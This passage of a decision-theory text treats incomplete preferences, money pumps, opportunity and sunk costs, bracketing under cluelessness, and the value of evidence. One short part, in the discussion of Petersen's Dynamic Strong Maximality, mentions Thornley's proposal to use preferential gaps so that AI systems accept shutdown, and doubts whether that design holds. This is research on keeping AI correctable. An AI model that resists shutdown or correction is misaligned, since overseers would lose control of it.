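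Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, also side with prospects. A fully informed version of the agent would have no preference between the boxes, but they argue that this doesn't permit the agent to have none. If a fair coin decides which of two boxes gets A+ and which gets A, the informed agent would prefer the box with A+, but the uninformed agent should be indifferent. Someone who knew how a coin had landed would rather bet on the right side than not bet, but for someone who doesn't know, not betting can be the only rational choice.

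Another defence of the argument from states is that only final outcomes matter, and the first box can't produce an outcome that the agent prefers to what is in the second. Francis and Gustafsson reply that this defence treats a state in which the agent has no preference as if it counted for neither side. An agent that reasons this way should prefer one gamble to another if it prefers the first gamble's outcome in some state and doesn't prefer the second's in any. Now let B be incomparable with both A and A+, and consider three gambles over three equally likely states.

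| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A+ | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A+ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A+ |

The agent prefers G₁ to G₂ because of state 1, G₂ to G₃ because of state 2, and G₃ to G₁ because of state 3, so its preferences are cyclic.

They suggest looking instead at the considerations that favour each outcome. In their version, the prizes are careers as a lawyer and a poet, and the extra dollar is added to the salary. If the coin lands one way, fulfilment favours the first gamble, and if it lands the other way, fulfilment favours the second by the same amount, so these advantages cancel out. The financial advantages don't quite cancel, because one gamble always pays a dollar extra.

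They also give a more formal argument. Consider an apple, an orange and poison. If a gamble gives an apple in one state and poison in another equally likely one, it surely doesn't matter which state has which. The same is true of an orange and poison. Now place the apple, the orange and the poison in three equally likely states, in that order, and make three exchanges:

1. Exchange the apple and the poison.
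2. Exchange the poison and the orange.
3. Exchange the poison and the apple.

The poison is now back where it started, but the apple and the orange have swapped places. The agent should be indifferent to each exchange, so by transitivity it should be indifferent between the first gamble and the last. Both gambles give poison in the same state, so the agent can ignore that state. It must therefore be indifferent to which of two equally likely states has the apple and which has the orange, even though it can't compare the fruits.

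By the same reasoning, swapping the vouchers in the second box doesn't change its value. After the swap, it contains the skiing voucher if the coin landed heads and the beach voucher if it landed tails, so the first box contains the same voucher plus a dollar either way. To reject this argument, you would have to give up transitivity, the principle of ignoring states with the same outcome, or the assumption about the poison, all of which are more plausible than the argument from states.

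Taking the dollar doesn't remove every difficulty. *Hard Choices Made Harder* proves that no decision theory for ambivalent agents can meet a small set of conditions that each look plausible. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, studies the requirement that an agent prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Agents with complete preferences always meet this requirement, but when preferences are incomplete, the requirement conflicts with Independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory.

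Francis and Gustafsson would give up Lederman's requirement. They imagine someone choosing between a job with a $160,000 salary and 35 days of vacation, and a gamble with equal chances of a job with $100,000 and 55 days or one with $200,000 and 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is less of both. Someone who values money and vacation linearly can reasonably prefer the certain job to the gamble, even without preferring it to either of the gamble's possible outcomes.

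The argument for taking the dollar also depends on the coin being fair. Suppose an undecided φ determines what is in the boxes instead, with the ski voucher in the first box if φ is true. If the agent gives φ a probability of p, and the ski holiday is worth d dollars more than the beach holiday, the first box is worth (2p − 1)d + 1 dollars more than the second. At p = 1/2 this difference is 1 for every d. At p = 0.6 it ranges from −99 to 101, for d between −500 and 500, so the agent can't compare the boxes even with the extra dollar. An agent with a credal set for φ usually can't compare them either.

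### Swapping one's way to a loss

An agent that chooses only once may take either voucher, but a series of permissible choices can leave it worse off. Suppose it has the ski voucher and a dollar (A+). Someone offers to trade these for the beach voucher, and then to trade the beach voucher for the ski voucher alone (A). The agent has no preference in either trade, so it may accept both and end up without the dollar it could have kept.

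This can't happen with ordinary ties. If the two vouchers were tied, the agent would prefer A+ to B and refuse the first exchange. Giving up transitivity doesn't help, because an agent that is indifferent between B and both versions of A may also accept both exchanges.

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson points out that this one is a poor scheme for an exploiter, because the agent might stop after the first exchange, leaving the exploiter with A+ and the agent with B. He still thinks that an agent that knows about both offers and accepts both is irrational, so at least one of its choices must be irrational.

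He argues that the second choice is not irrational, because A+ is no longer available and having given it up shouldn't affect what the agent does now. The irrational choice must therefore be the first. Whether the first choice is rational can't depend on what the agent does later, so the agent should refuse the first exchange whether or not it would accept the second. More generally, it should not give up an option for a choice that could leave it with something worse and can't leave it with anything it prefers. We can call this the precaution rule.

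The rule protects the agent from the two exchanges, but Gustafsson then constructs a series of four offers in which following the rule works against the agent. The agent starts with the ski voucher and knows all the offers in advance.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | skiing, $1 poorer; no more offers | offer 2 |
| 2 | skiing, $2 poorer; no more offers | offer 3 |
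| 3 | beach; no more offers | offer 4 |
| 4 | beach, $1 poorer | skiing |

The agent prefers each holiday to the same holiday at a cost, but no cost in the table makes it prefer skiing to the beach or the beach to skiing. It can keep its voucher for free by refusing everything. To decide about the first offer, it reasons backwards:

1. At offer 4, it has no preference, so it might do either.
2. At offer 3, refusing might leave it with the beach holiday and $1 poorer, which is worse than the beach holiday, and can't bring anything better. The precaution rule tells it to accept.
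3. At offer 2, refusing therefore leads to the beach holiday. It has no preference between this and skiing at a cost of $2, so it might do either.
4. At offer 1, refusing might leave it with skiing at a cost of $2, which is worse than skiing at a cost of $1, and can't bring anything it prefers. The precaution rule tells it to pay the $1.

The agent pays for a voucher it already had, and this time the rules require it to accept the first offer, not just permit it. Gustafsson adds that an exploiter could combine many such rounds, with payments that get smaller over time, and demand a large sum at the start for going away. He concludes that rational preferences must be complete. An agent can meet this requirement without ranking every pair of options in advance, as long as it has some way to rank any two when it compares them, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every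 sum.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley notes in *There are no coherence theorems* that money-pump arguments are not theorems, because their conclusions depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. The doubtful assumption here is that only the remaining options matter. Gustafsson applies the precaution rule even to an agent that is certain it will keep the beach voucher after the first exchange, which is hard to accept because such an agent risks nothing by making the exchange. Gustafsson replies that his argument assumes nothing about what the agent expects to do. An agent could avoid the money pump by treating its tie-breaking policy as binding, but its choice would then depend on something other than its preferences between the remaining options.

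### Policies that avoid the loss

An agent could refuse every exchange unless it prefers what it would get. Wentworth and Lorell model such an agent in *Why Not Subagents?* as a committee of two members, each with complete preferences and the power to veto a trade. If the agent has A+, one member vetoes the exchange for B, so the agent never ends up with A. But suppose it has A and is offered B in exchange for A, then A+ in exchange for B. A member vetoes the first exchange and the agent keeps A, though accepting both would have brought it A+. Both members would gain by agreeing beforehand to let some trades through, which would make the agent's preferences more complete.

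Thornley proposed a different policy, the Caprice Rule, under which the agent doesn't take an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, it can't take A, so it keeps B. According to a comment in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, the agent must look ahead when A+ comes later. If it foresees the offer of A+, it knows that keeping A means passing up something better, so it exchanges A for B and can then choose between B and A+.

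The rule has to apply only when the agent's preferences leave the choice open. Suppose the agent gives up A+ for B, the beach resort then burns down, and the only choice left is between A and nothing. A is worse than A+, which the agent turned down, but taking nothing would be absurd.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proposes a rule with this limit built in, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. Under this rule, the agent follows a plan that is acceptable given what is still possible and that was not worse than any other such plan available earlier. The agent therefore uses the past to break ties and settle incomparable cases, but never to choose against its preferences. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule with backward induction neither accepts a sure loss nor forgoes a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The agent's preferences only have to avoid cycles of "at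 least as good as" that contain a strict preference, so they need not be transitive.

With Gustafsson's four offers, an agent following this rule pays nothing. If it reaches offer 4, it has already turned down the free beach voucher, so it won't take the same voucher at a cost of $1, and it keeps the ski voucher. At offer 3, it can therefore have either holiday for free. Since it gets one of these free holidays by refusing the first two offers, it has no reason to pay.

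The drawback is that two agents with the same preferences and the same remaining options may have to choose differently. An agent that gave up A+ must keep B, while an agent that was given B may exchange it for A. This is Elga's objection about Sally again. An agent whose program carries out a plan can answer it, because the plan was better from the start than any plan that ends in A. The agent also needs a record of what it has turned down, or at least of its plan.

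In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley uses a choice between a scuba holiday and a safari to argue that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time. He concludes that preference and rational permission are related more subtly than people usually assume. On this view, lacking a preference between A and B doesn't by itself make it permissible to exchange one for the other.

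If past choices keep ruling out options, the agent might gradually behave as if its preferences were complete. This matters to Petersen because Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to design AI systems that willingly shut down when somebody presses a button. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, even though it picked the hay arbitrarily.

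For agents that don't know in advance which options will appear, he proves that no gaps in their preferences close if no new options appear. If new options do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how complete the preferences can become. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule merely moves the problem to the beginning, when the agent chooses its plan. This objection is serious for Thornley's purpose, which depends on how the system behaves after it has made a plan.

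An agent that only wants to avoid losses can follow a simpler policy: choose one complete ranking that agrees with all its preferences, and use it whenever they leave a choice open. If it decides to treat skiing as worth $100 more than the beach, it refuses all four of Gustafsson's offers and never exchanges A+ for B. It needs no record of the past, and two agents with the same ranking and the same options always choose alike. But it behaves as if it preferred skiing by $100, and it will refuse the beach holiday with an extra $99 only because it once picked that figure.

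## How do known costs and opportunity costs enter the choice?

Suppose that in the three-option bet, the agent has to pay a fee of 2 to take option a. The fee is part of a's payoff, so a now pays 8 if φ is true and −2 if φ is false. The fee isn't enough reason to take b, even though the agent has no proof that a is better. It would be enough if the agent knew that a and b were equally good before the fee. But the agent only lacks a proof that either is better, so a could still turn out to be worth the fee.

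### When a cost settles the matter

Let B be the amount by which option x's payoff exceeds option y's before any extra cost. Suppose the agent can prove that B is at least l and at most u, but can't prove any tighter bounds. An extra cost of k on x reduces its advantage over y to B − k, which lies between l − k and u − k.

If k is greater than u, this advantage is negative, so the agent can prove that y pays more than x. If k is less than l, the agent can prove that x pays more than y despite the cost. For any k from l to u, it can't prove either.

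In an exact tie, l and u are both 0, so any cost decides the choice. Likewise, the extra dollar decided the choice between Hare's two boxes because their vouchers were worth the same on average.

Before any fee, option a pays 10 more than b if φ is true and 8 less if φ is false. A fee on a must therefore exceed 10 to make a provably worse than b. A fee above 7 is enough to make a provably worse than option c, because a pays at most 7 more than c. With a fee of 7.5, the agent can therefore rule a out, although it still can't prove which of a and b pays more.

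These calculations measure the fee in utility. If the fee is in money, and money matters more to the agent after it loses its bet than after it wins, the agent has to work out the net payoff separately for each outcome.

Modal UDT handles costs badly. Suppose the fee of 4 applies to c instead of a, and φ stays undecided. Option c then has a provable payoff of −1, while a and b still have no provable payoff. Modal UDT chooses c, even though neither a nor b can yield less than 0. The provable-minimum rule stops choosing c once the fee exceeds 3.

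### The fee when φ has a probability

If φ has a probability p, option a is worth 10p − k and option b is worth 8(1 − p). So a is better than b when

p > (8 + k)/18.

Without a fee the threshold is 4/9, and each unit of the fee raises it by 1/18. A fee of 1 raises it to 1/2, and a fee of 10 raises it to 1.

The cost condition also applies to expected utilities, where l and u are the lowest and highest expected advantage of a over b. As the agent's beliefs about φ become more definite, a smaller fee can be enough to rule out a.

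| Probability of φ | Expected advantage of a over b, before the fee | b is better than a if the fee exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | −8 to 10 | 10 |
| Anything from 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.8 to 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4/9 | 0 | 0 |

A fee above 3.25 on option a can also make option c the best, which it never was in the original bet. With a fee of 4, for example, c is best if p is between 0.625 and 0.7.

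### Opportunity cost

The opportunity cost of an option is the value of the best alternative the agent gives up by taking it. When every option's value is counted after any fees, taking an option whose value is at least its opportunity cost is the same as taking an option with the highest value.

*Proof.* If V(x) ≥ OC(x), then x is worth at least as much as the best alternative, and therefore at least as much as every alternative. Conversely, if x is worth at least as much as every alternative, it is worth at least as much as the best one, so V(x) ≥ OC(x).

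The proof assumes that a best alternative exists. In the game where an agent names a number and receives that much utility, there is no best alternative, so no option has an opportunity cost.

At p = 1/2 and without a fee, the three-option bet looks like this:

| Option | Value | Opportunity cost | Value minus opportunity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| b | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| c | 3 | 5 | −2 |

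Only option a is worth its opportunity cost. The last column ranks the options in the same order as their values, and *A quantitative approach to choose among multiple mutually exclusive decisions* (2018) notes that this always happens under expected utility theory. This is because we subtract the best option's value from the value of every other option, and never subtract more than that from the best option itself.

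But the size of the differences does change. Option a is worth 1 more than b, but the last column puts it 2 ahead, because the agent has subtracted each option's value from the other's. This double counting can lead to a wrong choice. Suppose the agent learns of a fee of 1.5 on a. The fee reduces a's value to 3.5, below b's value of 4, so b is best. But if the agent subtracts the fee from the last column, it gets −0.5 for a and −1 for b, and wrongly takes a.

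A cruder mistake is to subtract the opportunity cost from only one option. If a is worth 5 and b is worth 4, the agent then rejects whichever option it subtracts from. Subtracting b's value from a's leaves 1 to compare with b's 4, so the agent takes b. Subtracting a's value from b's leaves −1 to compare with a's 5, so it takes a.

The opportunity cost of an option is the value of the best single alternative, which for a is 4. It is also a mistake to calculate this cost with hindsight, by averaging the best alternative if φ is true and the best alternative if φ is false. For a, these are c, which pays 3 if φ is true, and b, which pays 8 if φ is false. Their average at p = 1/2 is 5.5, more than a is worth. The same calculation gives 6.5 for b and 9 for c, so every option seems to cost more than it is worth. But an agent could average 5.5 from the alternatives to a only if it knew whether φ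 is true before choosing.

If the agent has no probability for φ, an option's opportunity cost is the highest payoff among the other options. This is 3 for a, 10 for b, and 10 for c if φ is true, and 8, 3, and 8 if φ is false. The agent can't prove the exact value for any of the three. Proving that a's opportunity cost is 3, for example, would prove φ. The agent can prove that c's is at least 8, which rules c out because c's payoff is only 3. But the bounds for a (3 to 8) and b (3 to 10) don't help it choose between them.

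Opportunity costs also depend on claims about options the agent doesn't take, and such claims can mislead the agent. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent with a spurious proof that taking the $10 would yield nothing would put the opportunity cost of taking the $5 at $0.

### Costs already paid

A sunk cost is a loss that the agent has already incurred and can't recover, whatever it does. If the loss is s, every option's final payoff is lower by s. Since V(x) − s ≥ V(y) − s exactly when V(x) ≥ V(y), the loss doesn't affect the choice.

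Suppose p is 1/2 and a ticket for option a costs 2. Before paying, the agent should take b, because a is worth 3 and b is worth 4. If it has already bought the ticket by mistake and can't return it, a is now worth 5, so the agent should take a. If it could sell the ticket for 1.5, it should sell it and take b, which would be worth 5.5 in total.

Sunk costs don't matter under any of the rules for credal sets, because lowering every payoff by the same amount doesn't change which options those rules allow. But under the rule that counts unprovable payoffs as zero, a previous loss of 5 would change the choice in the three-option bet from c to a.

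People don't always ignore sunk costs either. In a problem devised by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people imagine that on the way to a play they have lost either $10 in cash or a ticket that cost $10. In both cases they are $10 poorer and have to decide whether to buy a ticket. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* reports a replication in which 90% of participants would buy one after losing the cash, but only 77% after losing a ticket. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from over 2,000 people, also found an effect, with participants making an average of 10.64 purchases in a version of a problem with a sunk cost and 14.88 in a version without one.

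Drawing attention to opportunity costs may not make people treat lost time more like lost money. Earlier research had suggested that it would, but *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, a replication with 821 participants, found no sign of this. The replication did find sunk cost effects for both time and money.

### How well do people understand opportunity cost?

Ferraro and Taylor (2005), in *Do Economists Recognize an Opportunity Cost When They See One?*, put a multiple-choice question to 199 economists at a conference, about a third of them students. You have won a free ticket to an Eric Clapton concert, which you can't resell. Your next-best alternative is a Bob Dylan concert on the same night. A Dylan ticket costs $40, and you would pay up to $50 to see him. What is the opportunity cost of seeing Clapton?

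Ferraro and Taylor's answer is $10. Someone who sees Clapton misses a concert worth $50 to them but saves the $40 for the ticket.

| Answer | Share of economists |
|---|---|
| $0 | 25.1% |
| $10 | 21.6% |
| $40 | 25.6% |
| $50 | 27.6% |

Random guessing would have produced about the same result. Economists who had taught an introductory course did no better than the others. Among 358 undergraduates, 17.2% of those who had never taken economics chose $10, compared with 7.4% of those who had.

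Potter and Sanders (2012), in *Do Economists Recognize an Opportunity Cost When They See One?*, a reply with the same main title, argue that each of the four answers is defensible under some method of accounting. For example, $50 is defensible if you count the whole $50 as a cost and the $40 you save as a benefit. If seeing Clapton is worth v to you, you then see him if v + 40 is at least 50, that is, if v is at least 10. The usual definitions allow this reading. *Cultural Differences in Opportunity Cost Consideration* quotes one that mentions only "benefits foregone" and not the costs saved.

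Ferraro and Taylor had already considered this defence of $50, and replied that it doesn't explain why more than half of the economists chose $40 or $0. Potter and Sanders defend those answers too, arguing partly that what people will pay for one good depends on the substitutes available. O'Donnell (2009), in *The Concept of Opportunity Cost*, suggests more simply that some economists chose $0 because they remembered opportunity cost as whatever you have to give up, and the Clapton ticket was free.

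In a second survey, Ferraro and Taylor avoided the disputed term. They asked 34 economists for the minimum value they would have to place on seeing Clapton to choose his concert. Only 15 (44%) gave the correct answer, $10. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the wording explains only some of the wrong answers.

O'Donnell concludes that opportunity cost is a difficult concept and that it is optional in economics. The proof above supports the second point, because an agent that compares the values of all its options doesn't need the concept. Opportunity cost is more useful to people who forget they have other options.

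### Forgetting the alternatives

In a 2009 experiment by Shane Frederick and colleagues, people decided whether to buy a DVD for $14.99. When the other choice was not to buy it, 75% said they would buy. When the experimenters added that not buying would leave the money for other purchases, the share fell to 55%.

Later experiments have mostly found a smaller effect. *Opportunity cost neglect* (Maguire, Persson and Tinghög, 2023) combined 39 experiments with 14,005 observations in total. The average effect was 0.22 standard deviations, whereas Frederick and colleagues had found effects of 0.45 to 0.85. If half of a group would buy something without a reminder, a reminder with the average effect of 0.22 would lower the share to about 40%.

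Maguire and colleagues also found signs that researchers had left weaker results unpublished. When they excluded the experiments by Frederick and colleagues, these signs disappeared and the average effect fell to 0.16, so the effect is probably real but small. It also appears outside shopping. *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy* (Persson and Tinghög, 2020) reports a study of 957 people in which participants acting as policy makers were six to ten percentage points less likely to fund a public health programme when reminded of other uses for the money.

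The shoppers presumably already knew that they could spend the money on something else, so the reminder gave them no new information. Their mistake resembles that of Schwarz's chess player, who had all the relevant facts but didn't put them together. A logically omniscient agent would give the same answer with or without the reminder, unless it learned something about the experimenter from the wording.

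### Should a small known cost decide when everything else is unclear?

If the probability of φ can be anything from 0 to 1, charging a penny for a doesn't make b better under every probability. Yet the penny may be the only difference between a and b that the agent can be sure of, so it seems natural to choose b on that basis. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) defends a version of this idea for people who want to do good.

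Their main example comes from *Maximal Cluelessness* (Mogensen 2020). A donor can give to the Against Malaria Foundation, whose nets save children's lives, or to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. Saving lives seems far better, but it also affects population growth, and through it the economy and the environment, for a very long time. These later effects could be much larger than the immediate ones, and nobody knows whether they are good or bad.

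Suppose saving a child is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. Future generations lose 100 if the world's resources run out, and gain 50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 30% if the donor chooses Make-A-Wish, and anything from 20% to 80% if the donor chooses the malaria charity. (Kollin and colleagues start the range at 30%, but then the malaria charity could never be the better choice for future generations, and their argument needs this to be unclear.)

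| Charity | Child helped | Future generations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria | 10 | −70 to 20 | −60 to 30 |
| Make-A-Wish | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Neither charity has the higher total under every probability, so maximality permits both. Kollin and colleagues propose that the donor "bracket" future generations, setting them aside because it is unclear which charity is better for them. The malaria charity is then better by 9.

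The same reasoning applies to the fee if one person pays it and another receives the payoff from the bet. Since it is unclear whether a or b is better for the recipient, the agent should decide by the fee and choose b over a, even if the fee is only a penny. Under the cost condition, the fee would have to exceed 10.

The philosopher Brian Hedden objects to principles of this kind on the grounds that the unclear effects aren't tied, so there is no tie for a small known benefit to break. Kollin and colleagues reply that this begs the question, because on their view, if it is unclear which option is better for a person, that person gives the donor no reason either way. They add that bracketing can be a theory of what to choose without determining which option is better.

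This reply narrows the dispute. When the choice is only between a and b, maximality already permits the agent to take b because of the penny, but bracketing requires it. Hedden's point seems right about the value of the options, so the requirement needs other support, and Kollin and colleagues mainly appeal to the intuition about the charities.

The simpler of the proposal's two versions sets aside every person for whom the comparison is unclear and adds up the effects on everyone else. It can recommend an option that is certain to be worse overall. Suppose two programmes affect three people, and the probability of ψ can be anything from 0 to 1.

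| Programme | Effects if ψ is true | Effects if ψ is false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 | 11 |
| Second | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 | 20 |

It is unclear which programme is better for the second person or which is better for the third, so the simple version leaves both people out of the comparison. It then recommends the first programme because of the first person's gain of 1, even though the second programme is certain to do 9 more good in total.

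For this reason, Kollin and colleagues prefer a version that uses the largest groups of people for whom, taken together, the comparison is clear. An option wins if it is at least as good for each of these groups and better for at least one. Here the largest such group is all three people, so the second programme wins. In the charity example, the largest such group is the two children.

But this version can produce cycles. Consider three options that affect two people, with the probability of ψ again anywhere from 0 to 1.

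| Option | Effects if ψ is true | Effects if ψ is false |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| y | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| z | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

It is unclear whether x or y is better for the second person, so the choice depends on which is better for the first person, and x wins. For the same reason, y beats z. But z beats x because its total for the two people is higher whether or not ψ is true. These rankings form a cycle, as do those of Francis and Gustafsson's three gambles, for a similar reason.

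Kollin and colleagues suggest a rule that permits any of the three options when the agent makes a single choice among them. The rule is hard to accept because it permits x even though z is certain to do more good. If the offers come one after another, an agent that holds x and reasons backwards can also end up trading x for a slightly worse version of it.

Kollin and colleagues' rule for a series of choices avoids both problems. The agent first discards every plan that an ordinary comparison of totals rules out at some stage, then applies bracketing only to the remaining plans. In this example, it discards x and the worse version of x, then takes y over z. They admit that the rule may not always require the agent to gather information when it intuitively should.

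Bracketing is also useful only if some effects are clear. A commenter on *Bracketing cluelessness*, a forum post about the proposal, notes that even nearby effects may be impossible to compare if we don't understand how our actions cause them. This is less of a worry with a fee, because the agent can prove what it will pay.

A greater worry is that the verdict on the bet depends on how one divides up the effects. If the agent both pays the fee and receives the payoff, only one person is affected, and it is unclear which option is better for that person, so bracketing gives no verdict. But if one counts the agent when it pays and the agent when it collects as separate beneficiaries, the penny again determines the verdict. Kollin and colleagues suggest using short episodes of a life, or regions of space and time, as the units. A penny paid today can then settle the choice between two bets that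 pay out tomorrow, but not between two bets that pay out at the moment the agent pays it.

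## When is it worth waiting, gathering evidence or thinking longer?

An agent that can't prove which option is best may want to put off the choice. Whether that makes sense depends on what it could learn in the meantime. A logically omniscient agent learns nothing by thinking longer, but evidence can give it information that its beliefs did not imply.

If φ is about a dog in the yard, the agent can go and look. Evidence about an undecided sentence such as "the machine Z runs forever" is harder to find. Watching Z run doesn't help, because the agent can already prove what it would see. The agent also learns nothing from hearing that stronger axioms prove φ, because it can already prove that they do. But it can't deduce which axioms other people find convincing. If it thinks that experienced set theorists tend to be right about which axioms to accept, their opinion is evidence about φ.

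### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. He was criticising the view that a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Suppose you might bet on a horse called Eclipse. On this view, there is a correct probability that Eclipse wins given only that the champion jockey is riding, and another given everything you know about the race. Since both are correct, it is unclear why you should base your bet on the one that uses more evidence.

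The statistician I. J. Good answered this question in 1967 with a theorem about expected utility. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s but did not publish it, Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved a version in 1954.

**Theorem.** Suppose an agent can see the result of a free experiment before it chooses. If it updates its probabilities on the result and then maximises expected utility, looking first has at least as high an expected utility as choosing now. Looking first has a higher expected utility unless some option that is best now would still be best after every possible result.

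*Proof.* For each option x and result e, let

g(x, e) = Σ_ω p(ω and e) u(x, ω).

Let g(x, e) be the part of option x's expected utility that comes from cases where the result is e. If the agent chooses now, it must take the same option whatever the result, so the most it can expect is maxₓ Σₑ g(x, e). If it looks first, it can take the best option for each result, and it expects Σₑ maxₓ g(x, e). (The expected utility of x after result e is g(x, e) divided by the probability of e, so the same option maximizes both.) Let x* be an option that is best now. For every e, maxₓ g(x, e) is at least g(x*, e), so summing over all results shows that looking first is at least as good as choosing now. The totals are equal only if x* is among the best options for every e.

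Suppose the agent gives φ a probability of 1/2 and can ask a set theorist, who is right 80% of the time, whether φ is true. The values of g for the three-option bet are then as follows.

| Answer | a | b | c | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "φ is true" | 4 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 4 |
| "φ is false" | 1 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Sum | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7.2 |

If the agent chooses now, it takes a and expects 5. If it asks first, it expects 7.2, so the answer is worth 2.2.

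Skyrms shows in *The Value of Knowledge* that the theorem also covers learning by thinking, because it doesn't require any particular kind of evidence, only that the agent now trusts the probabilities it will end up with. An hour of thinking cannot change a logically omniscient agent's probabilities, so there is only one possible e, and the two expressions in the proof are equal. The hour is therefore worth nothing, and the agent should not spend it thinking if waiting has any downside.

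### What a report is worth

A completely reliable report on φ lets the agent take a if φ is true and b if it is false. If φ has probability 1/2, the expected value with the report is (10 + 8)/2 = 9, compared with 5 without it, so the agent should give up as much as 4 in value to get the report.

At other probabilities p, the report is worth 10p if p is below 4/9 and 8(1 − p) if p is above it. Its value is highest, at about 4.4, when p is 4/9 and a and b are tied. At p = 0.9 it is worth only 0.8. The agent should therefore be willing to give up the most for evidence when the options are tied, even though without evidence it makes no difference which one it takes.

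Evidence that couldn't change the agent's choice is worth nothing. For example, at p = 1/2, a source that is right less than 5/9 of the time is useless, because the agent would take option a whatever it heard.

Knowing when to stop asking can be harder. Suppose the set theorist has said that φ is true, which raises its probability to 0.8. Asking one more equally reliable and independent expert is worth nothing, because if she disagreed, the probability would only go back to 1/2 and the agent would still take a. But asking two more is worth about 0.7, because if both disagreed, the probability would fall to 0.2 and the agent would switch to b. An agent that considers only the next report can therefore stop too soon. A logically omniscient agent can avoid this without effort by comparing whole plans for consulting experts.

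### Waiting and doing nothing

Any loss from delay reduces what the report is worth. If waiting lowers the payoff by 1, the agent should give up at most 3 for the report. If every payoff instead shrinks by 5% a day, a free report is worth waiting for if it arrives within 11 days. The agent would expect about 5.1 after 11 days and about 4.9 after 12, which is less than the 5 from taking a immediately. The offer may also lapse. If waiting carries a chance w of ending up with nothing, it is worth 9(1 − w), so the agent should wait only if w is below 4/9.

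A logically omniscient agent gains nothing by waiting if no report is coming, because more time will not produce a proof of φ.

Doing nothing is also an option with a payoff. If it pays 0, the agent can prove that c is better. If it pays 6, perhaps because the agent keeps something it would otherwise give up, doing nothing is best for any p between 1/4 and 3/5. The report is then worth only 3 at p = 1/2, because the agent can get 6 without it. If the payoff of doing nothing also depends on φ, the agent needs a probability for φ even to evaluate doing nothing.

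### When free evidence does harm

Good's theorem assumes that gathering evidence doesn't change what the agent is observing. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is, which uses it up. The theorem also assumes that the agent expects to update correctly and then choose the best option. Someone who knows that he always chooses the worst option may be better off without the evidence.

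The theorem can also fail for evidential decision theory, which values an option by its expected payoff given that the agent takes it. Skyrms imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the second box before choosing, and the predictor is just as accurate about people who look. If an evidential decision theorist looked, she would take both boxes whatever she saw. Since taking both is evidence that the second box is empty, she refuses to look.

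An agent with a credal set faces the difficulty even without a predictor. Suppose its credal set allows φ any probability from 0 to 1. Somebody has tossed a fair coin, and the agent can choose between a sure 4 and a ticket that pays 10 if the coin landed heads. The ticket has an expected utility of 5 under every probability function in the set, so the agent prefers it.

Now someone offers to tell the agent, for free, whether the coin "matches" φ, which means that it landed heads and φ is true, or tails and φ is false. If it matches, the coin landed heads exactly if φ is true, so the probability of heads is now the probability of φ, which can be anything from 0 to 1. If it doesn't match, the coin landed heads exactly if φ is false, and the probability of heads again ranges from 0 to 1. Either way, the lowest expected utility of the ticket drops to 0, and an agent that follows Γ-maximin takes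 the sure 4. The agent can foresee this, so it would give up as much as 1 unit of utility to avoid being told. Statisticians call this widening of the range of probabilities "dilation".

Good's proof still works for each probability function in the set taken separately. But it assumes the later choice is best by the same function used to evaluate it beforehand, and an agent using Γ-maximin doesn't choose that way. E-admissibility has a milder version of the problem, because it permits both the ticket and the sure 4 after the news.

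Planning ahead solves this, as it did with Elga's two bets. The plan "take the ticket whatever I hear" is worth 5 under every function. An agent that carries out its plan can't lose by hearing the news, since it can always plan to ignore it. Evidence can also be very valuable to a cautious agent. In the three-option bet with the full range for φ, a reliable report raises the guaranteed payoff under Γ-maximin from 3 to 8.

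### A remote digit of π

People have to spend time and money on deduction, as they do on gathering evidence. In 1967 Savage described a difficulty this creates for his own theory. Expected utility theory requires a person to act on everything that follows from what she knows, so if she has to bet on a remote digit of π, she has to work out the digit, even if this costs more than the prize.

For example, suppose the prize for naming the digit is $10. Guessing wins one time in ten, so a guess is worth $1 and knowing the digit is worth $9 more. If the calculation would take $20 worth of her time, she should guess. But the theory requires her to give the right digit a probability of 1, so giving each digit 1/10 is incoherent. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox, but couldn't prove it.

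Hacking replied the same year in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (reprinted in 1988). He pointed out that Savage's problem concerns all logical consequences, not just digits of π, and distinguished several cases. In Savage's example, a method for finding the answer is known but takes too much work. In other cases, nobody knows a method, or someone knows one but the decision-maker has no access to it. An undecided sentence differs from Savage's digit because the theory contains no proof that would settle it.

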